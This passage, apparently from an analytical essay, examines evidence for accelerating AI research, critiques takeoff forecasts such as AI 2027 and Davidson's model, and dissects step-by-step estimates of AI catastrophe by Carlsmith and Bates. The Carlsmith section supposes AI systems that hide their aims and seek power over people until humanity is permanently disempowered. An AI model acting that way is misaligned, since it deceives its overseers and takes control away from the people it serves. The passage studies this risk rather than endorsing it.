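Outsiders can check very little of this. The company had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The evidence for acceleration also depends on models that nobody outside the company can test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the released models alone support a case for a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but argues that the internal models refute it. METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, which bears directly on the middle link, but thezvi notes that the company redacted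 the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other companies accelerate. AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, but METR takes no payment for such assessments. Its judgement is therefore more independent than Anthropic's own, though readers still have to trust it.

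### The claim that nothing has been observed

At the end of November 2025, a sceptic could say that there was nothing to measure. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no intelligence explosion had been recorded in the sixty years since Good described the idea. He wrote that attempts at self-improvement had produced modest gains over a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that humans had conceived every major new architecture.

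El Louadi supported this with two graphs. The first shows AI models' predicted error falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. He calculated it from the growth of training compute using a scaling law, so the line would have been smooth even if AI had been transforming research. The second compares research spending with annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The rising costs are evidence of diminishing returns, but the falling gains are much weaker evidence, because scores can't exceed 100% and the best models were getting close.

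METR's finding contradicts El Louadi's broader claim that progress depends entirely on human-controlled resources. He was writing only about a month into the period in which METR found the acceleration, and he could not have seen the unreleased models' scores. His narrower claim has held up better. According to Anthropic, Claude was not fully autonomous in any area of the company's research in August 2026, and nobody has shown that progress would keep accelerating with outside inputs fixed. The plateau in METR's NanoGPT test also resembles the pattern he described. However, his conclusion that recursive self-improvement was "unobserved" holds only if the term means full autonomy, which the feedback loop does not require.

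### The data that would help

Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like laboratories to publish. The main items, and what each would help to settle, are these:

| Data | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Whether efficiency grows threefold or tenfold a year |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms help as much when training compute is fixed |
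| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | How fast human research effort grows |
| Spending on experiments, by research area and over time | How fast that input grows, and whether it limits automated research |
| Spending on inference for research | Its weight in research effort, and a second estimate of ε |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | A cross-check on the growth of research effort |
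| Trials that randomly vary a team's labour and computing power | Whether AI workers can make up for a shortage of experiments |
| Randomised trials of more capable models | How much capability adds to researchers' productivity |
| Performance of AI working alone on real training problems | How much AI can discover without people |
| Spending on data, company revenue and the cost of raising money | The strength of the slower loops through data and investment |

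The trials with labour and computing power would be expensive. A laboratory could run them more cheaply with AI workers instead of people, or it could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' answers would have the same weakness as the staff surveys.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar list. It includes capital's share of research spending, whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the work. Anthropic's new figures cover some of this. For example, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. But the calculation needs the split between staff, experiments and inference, which this figure doesn't show.

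For now, publication is voluntary. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, says that the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy releases from companies, and that better transparency rules could improve it. McCandlish's objection applies less to much of the economists' list than to the evidence his company redacted. A laboratory could publish the share of its research budget spent on inference without explaining what its AI workers do, and that percentage would put a rough limit on the least understood link.

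## Dated forecasts from takeoff simulations and how they have fared

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation addresses whether AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, but it doesn't give dates. To get a date, a forecaster also needs an endpoint, such as AI that can do all of a company's programming, and an estimate of how far today's systems are from it. A computer program then simulates progress in small time steps. At each step, it calculates how much AI at the current level speeds up research and adds the resulting progress to the total, until the total reaches the endpoint.

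Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so forecasters run the program thousands of times, drawing each input at random from a range they find plausible. If half the runs have reached the threshold by 2030, the median date is 2030. The spread of dates reflects how uncertain the forecasters were about their inputs, but not the possibility that the equations are wrong.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

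In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a takeoff simulation with a draft report. He built on Bio Anchors, an earlier model of when companies could afford enough computing power to train AGI. He defines AGI as AI that could readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

His most important input is the computing power needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. His median estimate was 10³⁶ operations, about a trillion times what GPT-4 took, although better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. He also estimated that AI that could do all of the economy's cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much computing power as AI that could do 20% of them. In the model, investment grows steadily until a "wakeup" around 2034, when everyone realises how important AI is and spending jumps.

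Two feedback loops connect these inputs. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs and more research on chips and software. AI also does a growing share of that research. Davidson guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.8. In his simulations, automation shortens the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5.

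The blog Astral Codex Ten reproduces an example from the report. In it, 20,000 researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. If the company can run 100 million copies of its AGI, dividing the work among them gives 0.04 years, or about two weeks, for the next doubling, though the report says about a month. The division leaves out any extra duplication of effort among so many copies.

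Davidson's best guesses put the arrival of AGI at about 2043. He gave a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years, and a 25% chance that this would take less than one. He expected superintelligence within another year, unless people chose to slow down.

He acknowledged that much of this was judgement, and described the training requirement as the most subjective factor. Lowering it from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations raises the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 25% to 40%. His evidence for the 10,000-fold gap was mixed. The modest difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains suggests a small gap. But computers are already very good at some tasks and poor at others, so AI might do 20% of the work long before it could do the rest.

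Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, changed the model's inputs and found that the date moved easily, while the acceleration usually remained. The acceleration disappeared if extra researchers added very little or if tasks that AI couldn't do held up everything else. He also suspected that people who build such models keep adjusting the inputs until the date looks sensible, without meaning to cheat. In 2023 many people expected human-level AI in the 2030s or early 2040s, and the model's date of 2043 fitted that expectation rather well.

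In 2023 Alexander already thought the 2034 wakeup was much too late. The organisation behind AI 2027, which borrowed many of Davidson's modelling choices, later said that some of his key inputs seemed far off and that correcting them would move his median from around 2040 to around 2030. That shift would come from the inputs alone, with the model's feedback loops unchanged.

### Where the 2027 date came from

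In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Scott Alexander helped write. In the scenario, by March 2027 the leading company has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows later that year.

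The 2027 date in the AI 2027 scenario came before the published simulation. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They started in January 2024, when his median was 2027. By publication Kokotajlo had moved to 2028, and Lifland expected the superhuman coder in 2030. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, which is compatible with a later median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers treated it as a confident prediction.

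The simpler of the two published models extrapolates METR's time horizons. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and runs until the horizon reaches the length each forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The model then adds a few months for making the coder fast and cheap.

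The forecasters gave 45% weight to exponential growth in the horizon, 10% to slower growth, and 45% to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In all three cases, the model also assumes that AI speeds up software research as it improves. It assumes no such effect on the growth of computing power, which accounts for the other half of progress.

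The second model, which the group preferred, starts from the date when AI is forecast to match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold than the first, simpler model uses, and adds estimated time for the remaining obstacles, such as working on much larger bodies of code. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 in the first model and December 2028 in the second.

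### A curve with a built-in end date

In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the equations and the code. The author, a computational physicist who writes under that name, began with the faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the doublings take T₀, T₀(1 − α), T₀(1 − α)² and so on. All of them together take T₀/α, so the horizon at time t is

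H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

This is a slower version of Solomonoff's series. With T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, or in January 2029 if the count starts in April 2025. Neither the starting horizon H₀ nor the target horizon affects that date.

The table shows the formula's results for different values of α. It leaves out the research speed-up and the months needed to make the coder cheap, and uses 2,000 working hours a year.

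| Reduction in each doubling time | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's time horizon threshold for a superhuman coder is eighty times as long as Jurkovic's, but AI reaches it only about eight months later if each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. A Reddit user started the simulation at a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes and still got superhuman coders most often in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the size of this reduction, α, which the original code fixed at 10% in every run. Lifland's next version let it vary.

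The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, has a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should have a longer doubling time, so lowering the starting horizon without changing T₀ is inconsistent. But this doesn't help choose α.

The group relied on two arguments for faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon. First, an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by METR's definition, so if such an AI is ever built, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. Second, long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which might carry over from one long task to another more easily than specialised knowledge does.

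The first argument is sound if the AI succeeds often enough at every length, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. The AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay nearly exponential until quite close to the end. Lifland also estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. They implied reductions of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and 30% between weeks and years, so by his own estimate the curve accelerates too early. He kept it because he found no better curve that was equally simple.

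### The fit to past data

Any model of steady progress can also be run backwards. When titotal did this, the research speed-up implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3% to 30%. With the research speed-up included, the faster-than-exponential curve also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

Much of this came from a coding error. Lifland meant to interpolate the extra speed from AI, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 at the superhuman coder, but the program interpolated the total speed, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway along, research should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but in the program it was 3.06 times as fast. Fixing the error moved the median nine months later. It also made the faster-than-exponential curve fit much better when run backward, though the group admits the better fit was partly luck.

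After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group paid each critic $500. It still considers 30% a serious possibility, which is fair, but the median moved by about as long as the original gap between publication and the forecast date.

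The documentation for the more elaborate model shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, from which AI would match the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the program does not use this fit, but instead uses dates that the forecasters entered themselves. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The AI Futures Project replied that the documentation had explained the adjustment, though not clearly enough.

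Even a better-fitting curve would have left the forecast uncertain, because METR had only eleven data points. titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to them almost equally well. One reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reaches only a few months by then. In another exercise, titotal presented six curves, each with a plausible reason for ignoring some of the data. They put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. The group liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited the group's own blog.

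Critics and defenders of *AI 2027* disagree about how much a poor fit to past data matters. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal's standard is too strict in several places. This is fair for the oldest measurements, where horizons last a few seconds, but if a model's dates depend on acceleration, some acceleration needs to be visible in the past data.

One of the six curves came from running Jurkovic's median inputs through the original program, which still contained the error, and it reached his finish line in mid-2026. In August 2026 the group still placed even a slightly easier milestone in the future. That combination of inputs has therefore failed, though the fault could lie in the curve, the speed-up or the finish line.

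### The record since publication

In February 2026 the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the results were these:

| Prediction | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
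| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon, against a typical run of the model | 1 | 1.04 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon, against the published graph | 1 | 0.66 |

The last two rows use the same measurements. The graph on the scenario's website was a simplified curve that Lifland had drawn, not output from the model, and another coding error made it rise too steeply in 2025. Progress in METR's data was either on schedule or a third slower than predicted, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. The group apologised for the error and pointed out that the steeper curve had made the scenario's forecast harder to meet.

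The 65% also depends on how the group averaged its results. It weighted each category of prediction equally because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. The simple average of all fifteen is 75%, and the median is 84%. The prediction about the speed-up of AI research scored badly mainly because the group had lowered its estimate for early 2025, which left its end-of-year estimate close to the scenario's starting value. Forecasters outside the group made similar mistakes in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, overestimating SWE-bench scores and underestimating revenue.

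By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Kokotajlo used 75%. The scenario's chapter for early 2026, about the automation of coding, had held up well. The chapter for mid-2026 had not, because China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort and the leading American companies weren't yet secure against the kinds of attackers they could keep out in the scenario.

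### Dates that moved both ways

The group records its members' median dates for AGI, which it now defines as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
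| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier |

Both forecasters moved their dates later in 2025, after they had corrected the model and a METR study had found that AI slowed programmers down. They moved them earlier in 2026, after coding agents improved faster than they had expected. They seem to have been learning rather than trying to avoid being proved wrong, since they revised in both directions, gave reasons, and left the old dates on record. However, dates that move by a year and a half in three months can't have been very precise.

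Some forecast changes came from judgment rather than measurement. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both forecasters shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time after new METR results. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An automated coder is the slightly easier milestone, at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. At a steady four months per doubling, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months. It may be right, but METR's chart could not show that it is wrong, because it changes the horizon required rather than the measured trend.

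In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A typical run of the original model that matches the scenario predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's current tasks can't confirm that prediction, though they can still refute it if the horizon turns out to be well below 16 hours.

In August the group gave most weight to another measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up and assumed that the amount above one doubles every five months until the speed-up reaches twentyfold, the level he associates with an automated coder. The amount above one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Starting from the fourfold speed-up in Anthropic's staff survey gives September 2027, and starting from his lower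 bound of 1.04-fold gives the spring of 2030.

This endpoint is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the starting point is much harder to measure. Kokotajlo got almost the same date by extrapolating from revenue and from time horizons, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. However, he made all three forecasts himself, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have leaned towards familiar answers when choosing inputs. Alexander raised this concern about such models in 2023.

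The August version also corrected how the takeoff was modelled. After coding, the simulated AI improves at "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running, until it surpasses the top experts and then becomes superintelligent. The earlier version had left out the time needed to train a new model with new algorithms before they take effect. Including that delay, which Burtsev and Ord had made central to their models, slowed the takeoff somewhat.

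### What would count against the models

A missed date is limited evidence against forecasts like these. The corrected model gave a 70% chance that 2027 would end without a superhuman coder. The grading method also stretches the schedule when progress is slow. At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group says it also checks whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it hasn't said how large a departure would count.

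Since August the forecasts have also assumed that AI development moves as fast as is technically possible. This is sensible in a model of technology, since governments might slow the work down. But after any official or voluntary pause, the forecasters would have to decide how much of any delay in their forecasts to attribute to it. They could settle that in advance by publishing separate dates for pauses of different lengths.

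Another year of data may not narrow the forecasts much. A member of the AI Futures Project, when asked whether it should, said that on average it should, but that the group might become less confident if timelines seemed to be getting longer, because the probability would spread over more years. In that case, a forecast that was repeatedly pushed back would become harder to refute each time.

Some outcomes would still count heavily against the model. It gives a nearly 90% chance of an automated coder by January 2035, and Brendan Halstead, who added his own forecasts in August, gives 80%. Ten more years without one would be a serious failure for both forecasts. The faster-than-exponential curve can be tested sooner, because it predicts that doubling times will shrink. The group's current median estimate is that each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, so after five doublings the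 next should take about a third less time than the first, if the inputs to AI research keep growing at a steady rate. If doubling times stayed the same or lengthened, the curve would look wrong, though METR would need longer tasks to measure them.

The feedback from AI to research can be tested earlier, because in the scenario AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. This is encouraging for the scenario, although it concerns the overall pace of improvement. If AI had taken over much of the coding and models had improved no faster, that would have counted against the mechanism. But feedback below the threshold could also explain METR's finding, so the finding supports the claim that AI speeds up research but not the claim of a takeoff within a year.

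That claim will be hard to test until some company has an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median for the time from that point to superintelligence is about one year, and Lifland's is about two. If a decade then passed without superintelligence, and nobody had deliberately slowed the research, the takeoff model would be wrong, and changing its starting date would not fix it.

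## Catastrophe probabilities built step by step

Even if Kokotajlo's August forecast is exactly right, estimating the probability of catastrophe requires further judgements about the systems' goals, their access to power and the human response. A few authors have made these judgements openly by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities together.

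### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. He estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems he considers make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The table gives his premises in plain words, with his values and two variations on them.

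| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith's value | Ten points more | Ten points less |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 30% |
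| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** | **1.6%** |

Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. He expected ordinary testing to expose many faults, and companies have good reasons not to deploy a system that might turn on them. But a system could hide its aims, or a company under pressure from competitors could deploy it despite the doubts. On the fifth premise, he noted that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. But by the time AI had done this much damage, people would probably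 have ignored some warnings already.

Carlsmith called his estimates unstable and subjective, and the table shows why. A ten-point disagreement about any one of these premises is small, yet the two variations differ by a factor of eight. When he tried his own low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new values for the six steps in the report. Adding seven points to each step (and capping the last at 100%) would be enough to reach 10%, so the total can double without a noticeable change of mind about any single premise.

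### How much a takeoff would add

Of Carlsmith's six premises, the first is closest to what a takeoff model might establish. If a perfect model showed that these systems will certainly exist by 2070, that premise's probability would rise from 65% to 100% and the overall estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. The estimate would still depend on the other five premises.

The speed of takeoff could change those values too, and Carlsmith worries about a fast takeoff for much the same reasons as Ord. If, for illustration, a fast takeoff doubled the fifth value to 80%, the total would be 15.8%. Most of that increase comes from a judgement about how institutions would cope with rapid change, which doesn't come from a growth equation.

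Carlsmith thinks catastrophe could happen without a fast takeoff or a single dominant system. He points out that chimpanzees have lost out to humans collectively, even though no single human rules the world. If most capable AI systems were seeking power and ran most of the economy, he would consider humanity's position tenuous, no matter how gradually it had come about.

### Chains of steps and separate routes

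Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce a small number. Someone reluctant to assign any step more than 80% will get 51% from three steps, 26% from six and 11% from ten, even if every step is nearly certain. Carlsmith acknowledged this problem, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, and restated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. But he deliberately kept the versions consistent, so their agreement is only a weak check on the estimate.

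It is also hard to judge a step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and each of five steps towards disaster has an 80% chance if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers each step separately will give it 50%, and multiplying the five together gives about 3%. The correct answer is about 16%, because if the first few steps happen, AI is almost certainly hard to control, which makes the remaining steps likely.

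The opposite complaint is that catastrophe might not need a chain of steps. An argument is *conjunctive* if its conclusion requires every step to be true, and *disjunctive* if any one of several routes is enough. Three independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% chance each give a 14% chance that at least one leads to it. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since someone might build a dangerous system without any strong incentive, for example out of curiosity. He also leaves out people misusing AI that they control.

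Eli Lifland, later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's framing, in which humanity only has to avoid a catastrophe, biased readers towards low estimates. The alternative is to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which Lifland compared with Soares's view that the risk is more naturally disjunctive. The choice of framing can change the estimate greatly. If catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, each with a 70% chance, its probability is 24%, but if safety requires four things to go right, each also with a 70% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 76%.

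A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that an estimate of 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed like a lot. Carlsmith replied that assessing a claim without breaking it into steps is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to be true. He is right, and both framings are legitimate. A person whose probabilities are consistent should get the same answer from each, so if the answers differ, at least some of the inputs need rechecking.

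A conjunctive argument can still give a high probability of doom. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that leave us alone, or people reliably detect and disable systems with dangerous goals. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 90% chance of success given that the earlier ones failed, the probability of doom is 0.01%. At 50% each it is about 6%, and at 10% each it is 66%. If two people's estimates of the chance of each failure differ by a factor of nine, their estimates of doom differ by a factor of more than 6,000.

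Cappelen and colleagues consider the 0.01% estimate unreasonable because they see serious difficulties with every survival story. Their case against reliable oversight depends partly on their timescale of a few thousand years, over which small risks add up. For example, an annual risk of 0.1% amounts to a 63% risk over a thousand years. They also count a loss of human autonomy as doom, so their figures aren't comparable with estimates of extinction this century.

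### A network of disputed questions

Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) replaced the single chain with a network. Each node is a disputed hypothesis, each link represents how the answer to one question affects another, and the final outputs are the probabilities of various kinds of failure. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* explains the part about takeoff. In the model, whether software alone can produce an intelligence explosion depends on diminishing returns, upper limits and bottlenecks. The answer affects how fast the economy grows and whether one project pulls far ahead of the others. Later parts of the network use these results, along with results about misaligned goals.

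A network can show where people disagree, which a p(doom) estimate from each of them would not. On MTAIR's reading, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion. But Yudkowsky also expects a sudden jump in ability around human level, which would leave one or a few systems far ahead, while Christiano expects continuous progress and many comparably powerful systems. The economist Robin Hanson expects no explosion, but he does expect an economy that doubles in weeks or months.

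The links also allow for reasoning from an effect to its cause. If human-level AI is coming soon, for instance, then probably few breakthroughs remain.

More nodes mean more inputs, though, and some are very loosely defined. One node concerns how many breakthroughs remain before human-level AI. "Few" means at most two major new paradigms and nine smaller advances, but the project had not settled what counts as a breakthrough, so two people could enter the same answer and mean different things.

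*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* put Carlsmith's steps into the same kind of software and used probability distributions to represent uncertainty. The people who discussed the model thought that Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, but that an equally one-sided pessimistic structure would not solve the problem. According to the paper, they also recommended giving evidence from outside the argument, such as market interest rates, as much weight as the model's own estimates. Interest rates would presumably be higher if investors expected the world to end soon. If the model gave 10% and the outside evidence 1%, equal weights would give 5.5%, so this choice can nearly halve the result.

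### Bates's 1.6%

The lowest well-known figure from this kind of model comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by the health economist Bates (2022). It uses a method from a paper on alien civilisations by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. Estimates of the number of alien civilisations multiply many uncertain factors, and the average can be huge even when zero is quite likely. For example, if there were a 50% chance of ten billion civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the average would be five billion.

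Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them to assume that someone builds AGI and to give a probability for each of six steps to catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's, with no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. He then made 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by drawing a respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers.

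One very low answer makes such a product tiny, and a very high answer elsewhere can't compensate, since even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. Slightly more than half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. Bates summarised them with their geometric mean, 1.6%.

To take the geometric mean of two numbers, multiply them and take the square root. Bates applied it to odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and converted the result back into a probability. The choice of average makes a large difference:

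| Two estimates | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% | 50% | 9.9% | 50% |
| 1% and 49% | 25% | 7% | 9% |

In the first row, the geometric mean of probabilities gives 9.9% for both the event and its opposite, though the two should add up to 100%. Using odds fixes this, but critics argued that it still gives the wrong answer when the two estimates describe possible states of the world. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an event has a 1% or a 49% chance. Its overall chance is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. A bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't is worth $5 on average, but anyone who relied on the 9% figure would turn it down.

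The ordinary mean of Bates's 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%, six times his headline figure. With independent draws, this mean should equal the product of the ordinary means for the six steps, so the 18.7% was probably based on some other kind of average. The comparison with aliens also fails here, because the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to whether there are any, whereas averaging a probability over the possible states of the world gives the right probability to use for a bet.

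The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend as a way of combining the opinions of several forecasters. But if it is used that way, the spread in the data is disagreement between people, and Bates's conclusion that there is a better than even chance of living in a "low-risk world" doesn't follow. If a quarter of respondents say that a step is almost impossible and the rest say that it is almost certain, some of them may simply be wrong, and there may not be a one-in-four chance that the step really is almost impossible.

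Even one person can split the same uncertainty in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. The second split makes a low-risk world much more likely without changing the total risk. A split is useful only if it depends on a fact that people could discover, such as how hard it is to control AI's goals.

Drawing the estimate for each step from a different person also removes the correlations between steps. Someone who thinks AI is hard to align may, for related reasons, think it is hard to contain, but the artificial forecasts can combine one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containment. Bates admitted that his method was "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated, and that any bias among the people he surveyed would carry over into his result.

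His figure also covers only AI that is out of control. One of his six steps is the probability that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, which respondents put at 62.5% on average. Respondents who thought deliberate misuse was more likely gave this step a lower probability, which lowered the final risk estimate even though misuse could also cause a catastrophe.

### Visible premises, unmeasured inputs

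The same survey contains a better argument for working in steps, which is that they show where people disagree. Multiplying the self-described experts' answers gives 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for all respondents. The largest difference was over whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity, which the experts put at 76% and the whole group at 57%. Putting the experts' figure for that step into the whole group's calculation raises the total to 24.9%, so the step explains a little over half of the gap, rather than almost all of it as Bates thought. The two groups would still learn more by arguing about this step than about their totals.

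Researchers can also check some steps against evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that can be investigated, including that some AI systems will know they are in training and that capable, misaligned systems will seek power. Carlsmith's 20% doubt about his second premise came mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness would not be very useful. Companies now sell coding agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which is evidence that planning is useful. It doesn't show that strategic awareness is useful, because planning how to fix a program requires no understanding of power over people.

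Premises further down the list are harder to test by observation. Researchers can use a laboratory exercise to test whether a model hides its aims, but they can't measure how often a trillion-dollar failure turns into permanent human disempowerment. Data alone can't settle the last premise, because it also involves a judgement about what makes the future valuable.

Fermi's group could measure the quantities behind k one at a time, but no one can check Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise that way. Another careful person could read the same evidence and choose 20% or 70%, which would make the total 2.6% or 9.0%.

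## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

Careful people can assign the same premise a probability of 20% or 70%, so it helps to know what a larger group believes. Surveys only collect answers, while forecasting tournaments also pay participants for accuracy, have them debate each other, and score their forecasts on questions whose outcomes become known.

### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

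The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which asked researchers to assign probabilities to five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%.

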